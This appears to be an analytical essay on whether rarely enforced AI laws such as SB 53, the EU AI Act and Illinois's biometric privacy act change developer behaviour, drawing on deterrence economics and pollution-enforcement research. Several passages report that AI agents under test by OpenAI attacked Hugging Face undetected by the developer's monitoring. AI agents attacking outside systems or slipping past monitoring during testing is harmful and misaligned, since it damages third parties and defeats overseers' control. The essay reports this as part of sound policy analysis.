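# Rarely enforced AI laws and how they change what developers do

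## Why a company might obey a law that nobody enforces

Many AI laws carry penalties that authorities have never or rarely imposed. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of software that screens job applicants. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Each is, or for some time was, a rarely enforced statute, meaning a law in force that has led to few or no penalties, lawsuits or formal orders.

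Some companies surely ignore laws that nobody enforces, but a company choosing how to build a product this year has to consider lawsuits that might come in three or five years. It may also have reasons to comply that have little to do with courts. Anticipated enforcement, a company's expectation that someone will enforce the law later regardless of the current record, can in principle have much of the same effect as fines. The size of that effect depends on who can sue, for how much, and how far back their claims can reach.

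### How a law ends up with an empty record

Sometimes a law goes unenforced because nobody has the power to enforce it yet. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. The lack of fines in that year is therefore not evidence of how willing the Commission is to impose them, and every company knew when the power to fine would begin. Companies that break the law during such a period risk almost nothing unless the enforcer can later penalize conduct from before its powers began, in which case their liability builds up.

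In other cases the enforcer has the power to act but does not use it. Texas had a law on biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, for thirteen years before an attorney general brought a case under it. An office may be short of staff, busy with other work, or inclined to settle matters informally. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, point out that in most regulatory programmes officials formally prosecute only a small percentage of violations and deal with most of the rest through warnings, demands for repairs and repeat inspections. So companies can be under a good deal of pressure that a count of penalties does not show. A single new attorney general with different priorities can also change that count quickly.

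Other laws are rarely enforced because violations are hard to detect. A rejected job applicant cannot see that software ranked her low. Anyone can check whether an AI developer has published a safety policy, but hardly anyone outside the company can check whether its engineers followed it. Even the company may not know about a violation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If violations were this hard to detect, even a well-staffed and eager enforcer would bring few cases unless incident reports, audits or employees revealed them.

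How much comfort a company should take from a lack of enforcement depends on the reason for it. The company should take hardly any if enforcement will start on a known date, and a lot if violations can't be detected. If the attorney general just isn't bringing cases, the comfort lasts only until the next election, because a successor might bring them.

### Who can sue, and for what

A regulator is a standing agency with its own investigators, and it can often impose a fine itself, which the company can then appeal. Fines under the AI Act run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might get around the Act. An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, usually has to persuade a court. The office can win a civil penalty there and often an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Some statutes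 allow only the attorney general to sue. SB 53 is one of these, and its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

How a law counts violations can matter more than the size of the penalty. California's AI Transparency Act, a separate law from SB 53, sets a penalty of only $5,000 per violation, but under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* each day counts as a new violation. A company that neglects a single duty for a year therefore owes about $1.8 million. City attorneys and county counsel may sue as well as the attorney general, so dozens of public offices can enforce the act, compared with one for SB 53. A winning plaintiff can also collect its legal costs.

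A private right of action lets affected people sue for themselves. Illinois has one in its biometric privacy law, which hardly anyone used for years before lawyers filed thousands of cases. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, a plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if those are greater, along with attorneys' fees and an injunction. The company owes these fixed sums, called statutory damages, even if the plaintiff cannot prove any financial loss. Lawyers can combine thousands of such claims into a class action, and no public agency has to fund the case. An amendment that took effect in August 2024 allows each person at most one recovery when a company collects the same data repeatedly by the same method, so the potential damages grow with the number of people whose data the company collects, however often it scans them.

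### The deterrence model

Most economic thinking about deterrence starts with Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 essay, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice under risk. A person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the money equivalent of the punishment, p for the probability of conviction and U for the person's utility function. The expected utility of the offence is

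p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone indifferent to risk, who cares only about the average outcome, this comes down to Y − p × f. What a company gains by ignoring a law is mostly the compliance cost that it avoids, c. So it complies when

c < p × f

or in words, when compliance costs less than the probability of enforcement times the penalty.

A small probability can be enough if the penalty is large. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that bringing some AI systems into line with the AI Act costs as much as €400,000. Set against a fine of €35 million, that expense pays for itself once the chance of the fine passes about 1.1%. (The comparison flatters the Act, because its top fine applies only to practices that it bans outright.)

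Catching and convicting offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker concluded that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to push p close to zero and raise f until the product deters as many people as the state wants. On this view, rare enforcement can be a deliberate way to save money, provided that the penalty is enormous when it does come. A statute with few cases and a low cap on penalties saves money on enforcement but doesn't meet that condition.

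Evidence is mixed on whether people actually treat the probability and severity of punishment as interchangeable. Becker cited research on seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act, and found them equally sensitive to the size of a fine and its likelihood. Managers may calculate more carefully when answering a survey than they do at work, but they are surely a better guide to AI companies than people who commit felonies are.

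### Liability that grows while nothing happens

Becker's formula leaves out time. This is a serious omission for many statutes, because a company that breaks the law every day keeps adding to what it could owe, even if no one sues. This total, called accumulated liability, includes only past violations that are still within the limitations period, the time after a violation within which a plaintiff must file.

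Suppose the company's practice newly affects n people each year, damages are d per person, and the limitations period is L years. After T years of violation the exposure is

n × d × min(T, L)

The last term is the smaller of T and L. Exposure rises by n × d each year until the oldest claims start to expire, after which each new year of claims replaces an old one.

If a company scans the faces of 40,000 new people a year, under a law with damages of $1,000 per person and a five-year limitations period, it could owe $200 million after five years. A 5% chance of facing enforcement for the full amount would give it an expected liability of $10 million.

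| Years of violation | Exposure | Expected cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $120 million | $6 million |
| 5 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 8 | $200 million | $10 million |

If compliance would cost $2 million, paid once, the expected cost of ignoring the law equals that amount after one year and is five times as much after five. By then, even a 1% chance of enforcement would justify the expense. If the worst outcome under a law were instead a single $1 million penalty, the same 5% chance of enforcement would have an expected cost of $50,000, a fortieth of the cost of compliance. Even certain enforcement wouldn't justify the expense, because the penalty would still be less than $2 million.

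In the first case, the enforcement record is still empty in year five, but the amount at stake has grown fivefold since year one. An observer who counts only penalties would miss this growth. A company that starts complying in year five remains exposed for its past violations. That exposure falls by $40 million a year and takes five more years to reach zero.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, some of which favor compliance. The limitations period depends on who is suing. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the state's privacy agency has five years to act on a violation of California's consumer privacy law, but the attorney general has a default of one year to seek a civil penalty where no longer period applies. If L is one year, the exposure in the example never exceeds $40 million, and the expected cost of ignoring the law stays equal to the cost of compliance.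 If the company expects to settle for less than a fifth of the total, ignoring the law is again cheaper, even in year five. And if compliance costs $2 million every year, five years of it cost $10 million, about the same as the expected cost of ignoring the law.

But the example may understate the risk of enforcement, because it treats 5% as the total chance. If 5% is the chance in each year, the probability of at least one case within ten years is about 40%.

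### What the arithmetic leaves out

Counting only fines leaves out legal fees. Becker noted that his model could be extended to cover arrests and trials that do not end in conviction, and companies face the equivalent. In September 2026, California served OpenAI with a subpoena for information about incidents involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Answering such a subpoena takes up lawyers' and engineers' time whether or not a court ever finds a violation. But fees alone add little deterrence when the maximum penalty is low. If a company faces $3 million in defence costs on top of the single $1 million penalty, the expected cost at a 5% probability rises only to $200,000.

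The cost of an injunction doesn't depend on the size of the statutory penalty. A 5% chance that a court will order the company to withdraw a product worth $100 million to it has an expected cost of $5 million, more than twice the cost of compliance. For laws with small fines, an injunction may well be the threat that companies take seriously.

Attitudes to risk also matter. A risk-averse company would rather pay $10 million for certain than run a 5% chance of losing $200 million, so large accumulated claims deter it more than their expected value suggests. But a start-up with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1 million, and on paper it should take the gamble. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys many further refinements that economists have made to the basic model, including mistakes by the enforcer, settlement,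 self-reporting and repeat offences.

A deeper problem with p is that nobody at the company knows it. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) cites research showing that firms' perceptions of legal risk shape their behaviour far more than the objective likelihood of sanctions. For a new AI law with no cases behind it, p is little more than a guess by the company's lawyers, and a large settlement under a related statute could change that guess considerably. The effect of a penalty on companies other than the one that pays it is called general deterrence, as distinct from specific deterrence, which is the effect on the company that pays.

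### Reasons to comply besides fines

In this model, companies are what Thornton and colleagues, borrowing an older phrase, call "amoral calculators". To test this description, they telephoned 233 US firms in industries where the Environmental Protection Agency had recently won a serious penalty against another company. Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said they had done something about their own compliance after hearing of one. Thornton and colleagues conclude that most of these firms already complied for other reasons, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be punished.

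They suggest that many firms respond to the mere existence of a rule, much as a driver obeys a posted speed limit without looking up how many tickets the police write. They call this "implicit general deterrence", a mixture of vague fear and a sense of duty. It is the most hopeful idea in this literature for anyone who wants unenforced AI laws to work, but it depends on firms assuming that violators get caught, which makes sense in a country with "a history of significant regulatory enforcement". American polluters had lived with inspectors for decades by the time of the survey, while AI developers have no such history with AI regulators.

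A company may also obey to protect its reputation, since bad publicity can drive away customers, turn neighbours against it and attract closer scrutiny from regulators. In follow-up interviews at 34 companies, Gunningham and colleagues found that most of the large, reputation-sensitive chemical firms went well beyond what the law required, partly for this reason. Electroplating shops, which are small and which activists mostly ignore, rarely did more than regulation required. The best-known AI developers look more like the chemical firms, while an ordinary employer that buys hiring software looks more like an electroplating shop, but without the annual inspection.

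Publicity also depends on written commitments that outsiders can compare with a company's conduct. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

Investors and customers can privately press a company to comply. A bank or hospital buying an AI system may require the supplier to promise in the contract that the product complies with the law. If the product breaks the law, the supplier has also breached the contract, and the customer can sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. Investors may ask about unresolved legal exposure before investing, and may factor a possible $200 million liability into the company's valuation well before anyone sues.

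Employees matter most for laws whose violations are hard to detect, because they see what outsiders cannot. SB 53 protects some employees who report risks, though Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The bill text posted by the law firm Sidley also exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a report can make enforcement more likely but adds little to the company's risk of public embarrassment.

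Some people obey a law because they think they ought to. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) divides theories of compliance into those based on incentives and those based on norms, and notes that people may scrupulously follow a rule they regard as legitimate even when nobody monitors them. Almost half the managers whom Gunningham and colleagues interviewed gave this kind of reason for complying. Thornton and colleagues add that the officials in charge of compliance are often professionals, such as environmental engineers or chief nurses, with a strong sense of duty about the rules of their field. Managers have an incentive to describe themselves this way to a researcher, so the interview figure may be inflated. Thornton and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from a study of nursing homes, which found virtually no correlation between how well homes complied and how likely or severe their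 managers thought punishment would be. It is much less clear whether AI safety staff hold a comparable position in their companies, with the standing to stop a release.

Finally, a company's own statements can be used against it in a suit under another law. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), but California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition law and a public-nuisance statute, neither written with AI in mind. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. If courts accept arguments like this, a safety document has legal weight even where the statute that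 required it goes unenforced. Companies may respond by keeping their promises or by promising less.

### What counts as a change in conduct

A company's reaction to a law can be shallow or deep, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. The shallowest reaction is to produce documents, such as a new policy on the website, an audit report or a published framework. Documents tend to make up most of the evidence because they are cheap to produce and easy for outsiders to count. But they may be all that changes. Symbolic compliance means satisfying a law on paper, through policies and documents, without changing the practice the law is supposed to regulate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that the AI Act encourages something close to this, because high compliance costs push firms to avoid as many of the requirements as they can, while heavy fines push them to follow the letter of the rest.

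A company may go further and change its product by adding a consent screen, labelling AI-generated images, switching off face recognition or keeping the product out of a market. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, lists legal concerns among the reasons. These include "regulatory flight", in which an organisation chooses not to develop a technology in a region with stricter rules. Users and journalists can usually verify product changes by trying the product. If a company withdraws a product, that may or may not be what the legislature wanted.

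A company's safety practice is what it does out of public view, including how it tests a model before release, who watches the model during testing, and whether a bad result delays a launch. For laws about catastrophic risk, these practices matter most, but the evidence about them is also the most limited. SB 53 tries to tie practice to documents by making a large developer liable if it doesn't follow its own published framework. This liability gives the framework some force, but it also gives the people drafting it a reason to be vague.

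A change at any level may have had a cause other than the law. Some AI developers published safety policies years before any statute required them to, and a policy that a company would have adopted anyway is not evidence of deterrence. Timing and geography provide better evidence, such as a feature that appears the month a law takes effect or a setting that a company changes in Illinois but not in Ohio.

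## Pollution law: the measured effect of rare inspections and small fines

Researchers need to see unpunished violations as well as punished ones to measure how a law affects companies. This is easier in pollution law than in most fields, because large American factories that discharge into rivers must report their discharges every month, whether or not an inspector visits. Economists can therefore compare plants' discharges with how regulators responded.

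### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington surveyed evidence that US regulators seldom inspected plants and rarely fined them, and that most plants complied anyway. Companies that only compared the cost of compliance with the expected fine should have broken the rules far more often. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) cites similar evidence from Canada.

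Harrington's explanation was that regulators remember which plants have broken the rules. Suppose an agency rarely inspects plants in good standing, and when it catches one in violation, it puts the plant on a watch list instead of fining it. Plants on the list face frequent inspections and the maximum fine, and they can get off it only by passing an inspection. Complying therefore lets a listed plant avoid a fine this year and gives it a chance to return to good standing, where inspections are rare.

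Let K be the maximum fine, p₁ the yearly chance of inspection for a plant in good standing, p₂ the chance for a plant on the list, and u the chance that a passed inspection gets the plant off the list. Let β be the value today of a dollar next year. With Harrington's rules put into Friesen's general version of the model, a plant on the list will comply if doing so costs no more per year than

p₂ × K × [1 + β × u × p₂ / (1 − β × (1 − p₁))]

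Here p₂ × K is the ordinary expected fine, and the rest is the value of getting off the list. Suppose the maximum fine is $50,000, the inspection chances are 10% and 50%, and β is 0.9.

| Chance that a passed inspection gets the plant off the list | Most it will spend per year to comply | Share of time it complies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $84,000 | 17% |
| 50% | $55,000 | 29% |
| 10% | $31,000 | 67% |

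In the top row the plant will spend up to $84,000 a year, more than three times its expected fine of $25,000, because passing an inspection earns it an average of ten years in good standing. But it violates again during those years, so it complies only a sixth of the time. The agency can raise that share by releasing plants more slowly, which makes release worth less to them. Friesen points out that the scheme has no advantage for an agency that wants full compliance, since a plant that always complies never has to fear the list. So the model explains how a regulator can get more compliance from a small budget, but not why nearly everyone in an industry would comply nearly all the time.

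The model has other weaknesses. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that the result may not hold if plants differ and the regulator does not know their costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts when laboratory participants were moved between two such groups. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to induce better compliance in others.

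Still, escalating against repeat offenders seems to matter a good deal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposes high fines on repeat air polluters and formally labels them high priority violators. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, fitted a model to how plants behaved under this policy. They calculated that without escalation, pollution damages would rise by 164% if fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damages unchanged.

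Companies' compliance despite rare inspections and small fines may also be less puzzling than it seems. Thornton and colleagues cite a 2003 EPA survey in which about a quarter of the 6,600 facilities with the largest discharges had engaged in "significant noncompliance". And if regulators overlook small violations but punish serious ones heavily, the average fine understates the threat to a company considering a serious violation.

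### One fine and its neighbours

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) estimates the effect of a single penalty. The study followed 217 large US pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year. The mills reported 423 violations of their limits on two common pollutants, and regulators responded with 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. Fifteen of the 23 regulatory authorities imposed no fines for these pollutants in those nine years.

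Shimshack and Ward then asked whether a mill was less likely to commit a violation if its regulator had fined any mill in the state during the previous year, and whether the fined mill reacted more strongly than the others. They controlled for inspections, formal notices, mill capacity, local unemployment and differences between states and years. They also accounted for regulators inspecting troublesome mills more often, which would otherwise make inspections seem to cause violations.

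In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds at mills across the state. Nearly all of this drop was general deterrence, as other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill, and the extra effect on the fined mill was too small to distinguish from zero. Issuing a fine mattered more than its size, and a 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%. Formal notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and one more inspection reduced violations much less than one more fine did.

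By the second year, the estimated reduction had fallen to about 27%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. If the effect fades this quickly, a state that fines one mill every five years gets little from each fine for most of those five years.

The estimated two-thirds reduction in violations warrants caution, partly because it rests on only 24 fines by eight authorities. A regulator that issues a fine may also be getting tougher in ways the statistical controls would miss, such as phoning mills with warnings. The reduction is small in absolute terms, at slightly more than one mill in a hundred, because only about 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. But the finding doesn't depend on elaborate statistics, since a simple comparison of the years after a fine with other years showed a 62% reduction.

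Mills might also have responded to a fine by lying on their monthly reports. Shimshack and Ward checked this by comparing reported compliance in months with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference. Honest reporting is plausible because employees can go to jail for false reports.

Research on other kinds of corporate wrongdoing is less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the studies available up to 2012 for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews in social science. Goudie's plain-language summary for Campbell describes a small but consistent deterrent effect of regulatory interventions on offending by individuals. The evidence for companies is less clear. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), by the same team, pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of laws, punishments,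 regulatory policy and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and the result varied with the type of study. Schell-Busey and colleagues complain that researchers define corporate crime inconsistently, which may partly explain the variation. An average over such different offences and penalties doesn't refute the result for paper mills, but it is a good reason not to expect a two-thirds reduction elsewhere.

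### What managers heard about the fines

A fine on another company can affect a manager only if the manager hears about it. The telephone survey by Thornton and colleagues suggests that most managers have only a vague idea of these fines. The typical respondent could recall eight fines anywhere in the United States over the past year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. When interviewers described a real case and asked respondents to guess the fine, 68% of those who gave a figure were too low by a factor of about ten.

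The managers also did not behave as if they were calculating risks. Those who thought a fine more likely were not significantly more likely to have acted after hearing of another company's penalty, but those who could describe particular cases were. The most common response was to review existing programmes, which 57% of firms said they had done, while 32% said they had installed new equipment. These figures are self-reported and cover any time a firm had reacted to such news. Thornton and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 20% responded to the specific case the researchers had picked from their industry.

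Shimshack and Ward interpret their result as learning. When a mill sees a neighbour fined, it concludes that its regulator is stricter than it thought and adjusts. Thornton and colleagues would say that news of the fine reminds managers who already mean to comply to check the treatment plant. Both explanations fit the mill data. But a reminder wouldn't change the mind of a company that knowingly breaks the law, whereas evidence of a stricter regulator might.

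Enforcement also reassures people who comply that cheaters get caught. Thornton and colleagues quote Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of people would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the 5% got caught. If he was right, most people could obey an unenforced law for some time, but compliance would then fall quickly once the 75% noticed that cheating was safe.

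### Fear, social pressure and routine

Fear of penalties explains compliance better at small companies than at large ones. Of the electroplaters whom Gunningham and colleagues interviewed, 90% believed that the threat of fines and prison was a powerful motive in their industry, and 60% saw closing as the only alternative to complying. A shop that gets by month to month cannot absorb a fine that a chemical company would barely notice. Experience of punishment may add to this fear. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports that managers' own past penalties were an important influence on their choices, as were staff attitudes towards environmental protection. Shimshack and Ward, by contrast, found no clear extra effect on the mill that paid the fine. Their data came from mills' reports of actual discharges, while the managers were answering hypothetical questions.

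Large chemical companies described a different kind of pressure. For many of them, the turning point was the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Chemical companies around the world responded by creating a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. They did so because they feared how the public would react to another Bhopal, not because a regulator had fined them. This kind of pressure depends on public attention. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) examines trucking, an industry of many small firms, as a case in which it falls short.

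Routine is another reason companies comply. Almost half the electroplaters mentioned a fine or prison sentence, or the wish to avoid one, when explaining an important improvement. But they rarely mentioned sanctions when describing the effect of regulations. They said they had changed because the rule had changed, though Gunningham and colleagues think they assumed that violations would eventually be punished. Once a company has bought the equipment and trained someone to run it, compliance may continue without anyone deciding on it again.

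The best evidence that routines can outlast enforcement comes from employment law. In the 1970s US employers set up offices to handle new federal rules on matters such as equal opportunity and workplace safety. Dobbin and Sutton, in *Strength of a Weak State*, found that employers kept creating these offices even after the Reagan administration curtailed enforcement. By then middle managers were justifying them in a new way, as a cost-effective means of improving loyalty and productivity. An AI company's safety team could survive in the same way if its managers can persuade colleagues that testing sells products, but it would be in more danger if it mainly delays products.

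How an agency enforces a law may influence whether routines form. Kalev and Dobbin's *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* contrasts two ways the US government fought job discrimination. Lawsuits made discrimination costly. The Labor Department's compliance office could not sue, but it could review how federal contractors hired and promoted people, and bar them from government work. A review makes a company go through its procedures with an official, whereas a company threatened with a lawsuit has to work out for itself what to change.

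### Offices, policies and privacy officers

But an office that outlives enforcement may not do much. Sociologist of law Lauren Edelman developed the theory of symbolic compliance from the same field. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that Congress had banned discrimination without defining it clearly, that the rules dealt more with procedures than with results, and that enforcement was weak. Employers needed to show they were trying, so they created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast about her work, employers at first responded in many ways, and the responses that successfully showed effort then spread to other organisations.

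This doesn't require bad faith. A grievance office that reduces discrimination looks much the same from outside as one that merely processes complaints. Edelman also argued in 1999 that what companies do influences the law. Once most large employers have a grievance procedure, judges start to treat having one as evidence of compliance. So if a law is vague, the companies that respond to it first may partly define what it requires. This is a serious concern for AI laws under which developers write their own safety frameworks.

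Vague law and patchy enforcement don't always lead to empty gestures, however. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan largely accept the usual criticism that American privacy statutes are weak, incomplete and confusing. Yet the chief privacy officers they interviewed at US companies said that unclear law and occasional enforcement strengthened their position. If nobody can say exactly what the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, will object to next, a company needs somebody senior to make predictions, not a junior employee with a checklist. When another company gets into trouble, that person can use the case to argue for more funding.

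Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom in their book *Privacy on the Ground*. They report that privacy management was strongest in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where regulation was more rule-bound, tended towards compliance processes that did not shape everyday practice. Edelman's theory suggests nearly the opposite, since it holds that ambiguous law produces symbolic compliance.

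I would not put too much weight on the contrast.

The American officers had been picked out by their peers as leaders in the field, so they probably came from companies where privacy staff had unusual influence. They were also not neutral judges of how much privacy officers matter. However, Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove, a privacy scholar who interviewed them about the book, that they also spoke to regulators and to engineers at the same firms. The officers' situation was also far from one without enforcement, because they could point to an active agency and their colleagues had heard of companies it had pursued.

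### Days when nobody measures

If companies comply partly because someone is measuring, they may comply less when the measuring stops. Many US air monitors operate on only one day in six, on a predictable schedule, but satellites also pass over on the other days. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used the satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was significantly worse on the days when they were off.

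The average gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was small, at 1.6%, according to Slashdot's summary, *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021). Where authorities retired a monitor, pollution on the former monitoring days rose to match the other days, which is strong evidence that the monitoring schedule caused the gap. The places with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining and wood-product manufacturing, according to the American Economic Association. Cities may also have helped lower pollution on monitored days. They issued more air-quality warnings on those days, and cities that exceed the federal limits have their own reasons to want low readings.

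Some local authorities seem to have interfered with pollution measurements. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, examined whether monitors stopped working on days when the local government had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on such days. The study covered more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

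### Before enforcement starts and after it fades

Hardly any of this research covers the period between a law's passage and the day it takes effect. One Ohio electroplater told Gunningham and colleagues that the shop had made all its improvements "because of regulations coming aboard or those already there", which suggests that some owners prepare in advance. They would have to start early if a rule required a treatment system that takes months to install, but a company that only has to publish a document can wait until the last week.

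There is somewhat better evidence that companies react to penalties they merely expect. Shimshack and Ward cite Sarah Stafford's finding that violations of hazardous-waste rules fell after the maximum penalty went up. She had no data on the penalties regulators actually imposed, so the higher maximum may have come with tougher enforcement. They also cite a study by Deily and Gray, which found that US steel mills were more likely to shut down if they looked likely to face substantial regulatory action, though lawmakers may not have intended that result.

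The effects of declining enforcement remain uncertain, and the United States is now testing them. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025) describes a decline over about twenty years. The EPA's enforcement office had about 3,200 staff before the 2008 financial crisis, 2,400 during Donald Trump's first term and 2,700 under Joe Biden. Pollution still generally fell. Habitual compliance may be part of the reason, but old plants also closed, others modernised, and state regulators kept working.

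Accounts of EPA enforcement in 2025 appear to conflict. EPA (2026) reports nearly 8,300 inspections in fiscal year 2025, the second-highest number in eight years, and 2,127 concluded civil cases, the most in nine years. EDGI's *Making America Polluted Again* (2026), from a group that tracks environmental data, compares the agency's 2025 record with the previous two decades. According to The New Republic's *The Quiet Way Trump Has Made Life Easier for Polluters*, the report found that inspections fell by 15% for drinking water, 14% for air pollution and waste, and 5% for water pollution, and that many more violations led to no fine. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because the federal fiscal year began in October 2024, before the change of president, and cases the EPA concluded in 2025 may have started several years earlier.

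In December 2025 the EPA formally adopted a "compliance first" approach, under which staff work with suspected violators before starting any action that could lead to a fine, according to Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA’s Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds*. Shimshack and Ward's results suggest that violations should rise within a year or two of the last fine. If firms comply mainly out of routine and duty, the rise should be slower. It is too early to tell from discharge data which prediction is right.

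### From paper mills to AI developers

The pollution studies examine rare fines under regular observation. Regulators inspected a paper mill about once a year, and the mill reported its discharges every month under a permit that set exact limits. Regulators therefore knew about most violations and chose not to fine them. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a set computing threshold. It has no equivalent of the annual inspection, and there is no agreed unit for reporting how carefully a developer tested a model, so regulators may never learn that a violation took place.

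Self-reporting can partly make up for rare inspections. Achim and Knoepfle (2024) built a theoretical model of a regulator that must pay for an inspection to see whether a company complies, and that cannot commit in advance to any enforcement policy. They show that the regulator can still get the company to make a full effort and report its own failures truthfully, because the two deal with each other repeatedly. But their regulator does inspect and impose fines. A law that relies on self-reports without inspections or fines depends heavily on companies being honest. Self-reporting also works only if the company knows what happened, which isn't always the case. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

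Zou's result suggests that tests on a known schedule can mislead. A developer usually knows which evaluations it will publish and when, so it can put its best staff and most careful procedures into those. Outsiders who read the published results have no equivalent of Zou's satellite data to show what happens during the rest of the year.

The small number of frontier developers should make AI laws easier to enforce but makes their effects harder to measure. Most of the managers in Thornton and colleagues' survey had not heard of a major penalty in their own industry, whereas every frontier developer would know within hours if California fined one of them. General deterrence should therefore work better among AI companies than among electroplaters. A regulator with only a handful of companies to watch also needs Harrington's watch list less, provided it has the staff and legal power to watch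 any of them. But nobody will be able to repeat the paper-mill study on five or ten companies, so evidence about frontier AI laws will have to come from individual cases, and other explanations will be much harder to rule out.

The effect of a small fine probably depends most on the kind of violation. The mills in Shimshack and Ward's sample discharged, on average, only about 35% of what their permits allowed, and much of the difference between compliance and violation came down to maintenance, production levels and staff attention. A $48,000 fine on a neighbouring mill can be enough to make a manager fix a pump. AI laws contain similar duties, such as publishing a document on time or reporting an incident by a deadline, and an occasional small fine may well keep companies meeting those deadlines. But a developer that holds back a finished model because a safety test went badly could lose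 its lead over a competitor, and the evidence from the paper mills gives no reason to think that a small fine on another company would persuade it to take that risk.

Pollution law is also older than AI law. Thornton and colleagues say their research has little bearing on newer regulatory programmes, where news of actual penalties may matter more. The first few penalties under AI laws, or their continued absence, could therefore shape what companies assume about those laws for years.

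## Illinois's biometric privacy law: unused for years, then thousands of lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has no regulator. Only people whose data a company has mishandled can enforce it, by suing. None of them filed a class action for more than six years after the act took effect in October 2008. Since then they have filed thousands, and Facebook alone has agreed to pay $650 million. Companies' duties under the act have hardly changed since 2008, so Illinois offers a rare chance to compare the same law with and without enforcement.

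### What companies have to do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting the data, why, and how long it will keep and use it. The person must then sign a release. An employer may make signing a condition of the job, so a company can fingerprint its whole staff if it first gives them notice and gets their signed releases.

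The company must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data before destroying them. It must destroy them once they are no longer needed for their original purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data, and it may share them only with consent or under a few exceptions, such as a warrant. The act exempts government agencies, contractors working for them, and financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules.

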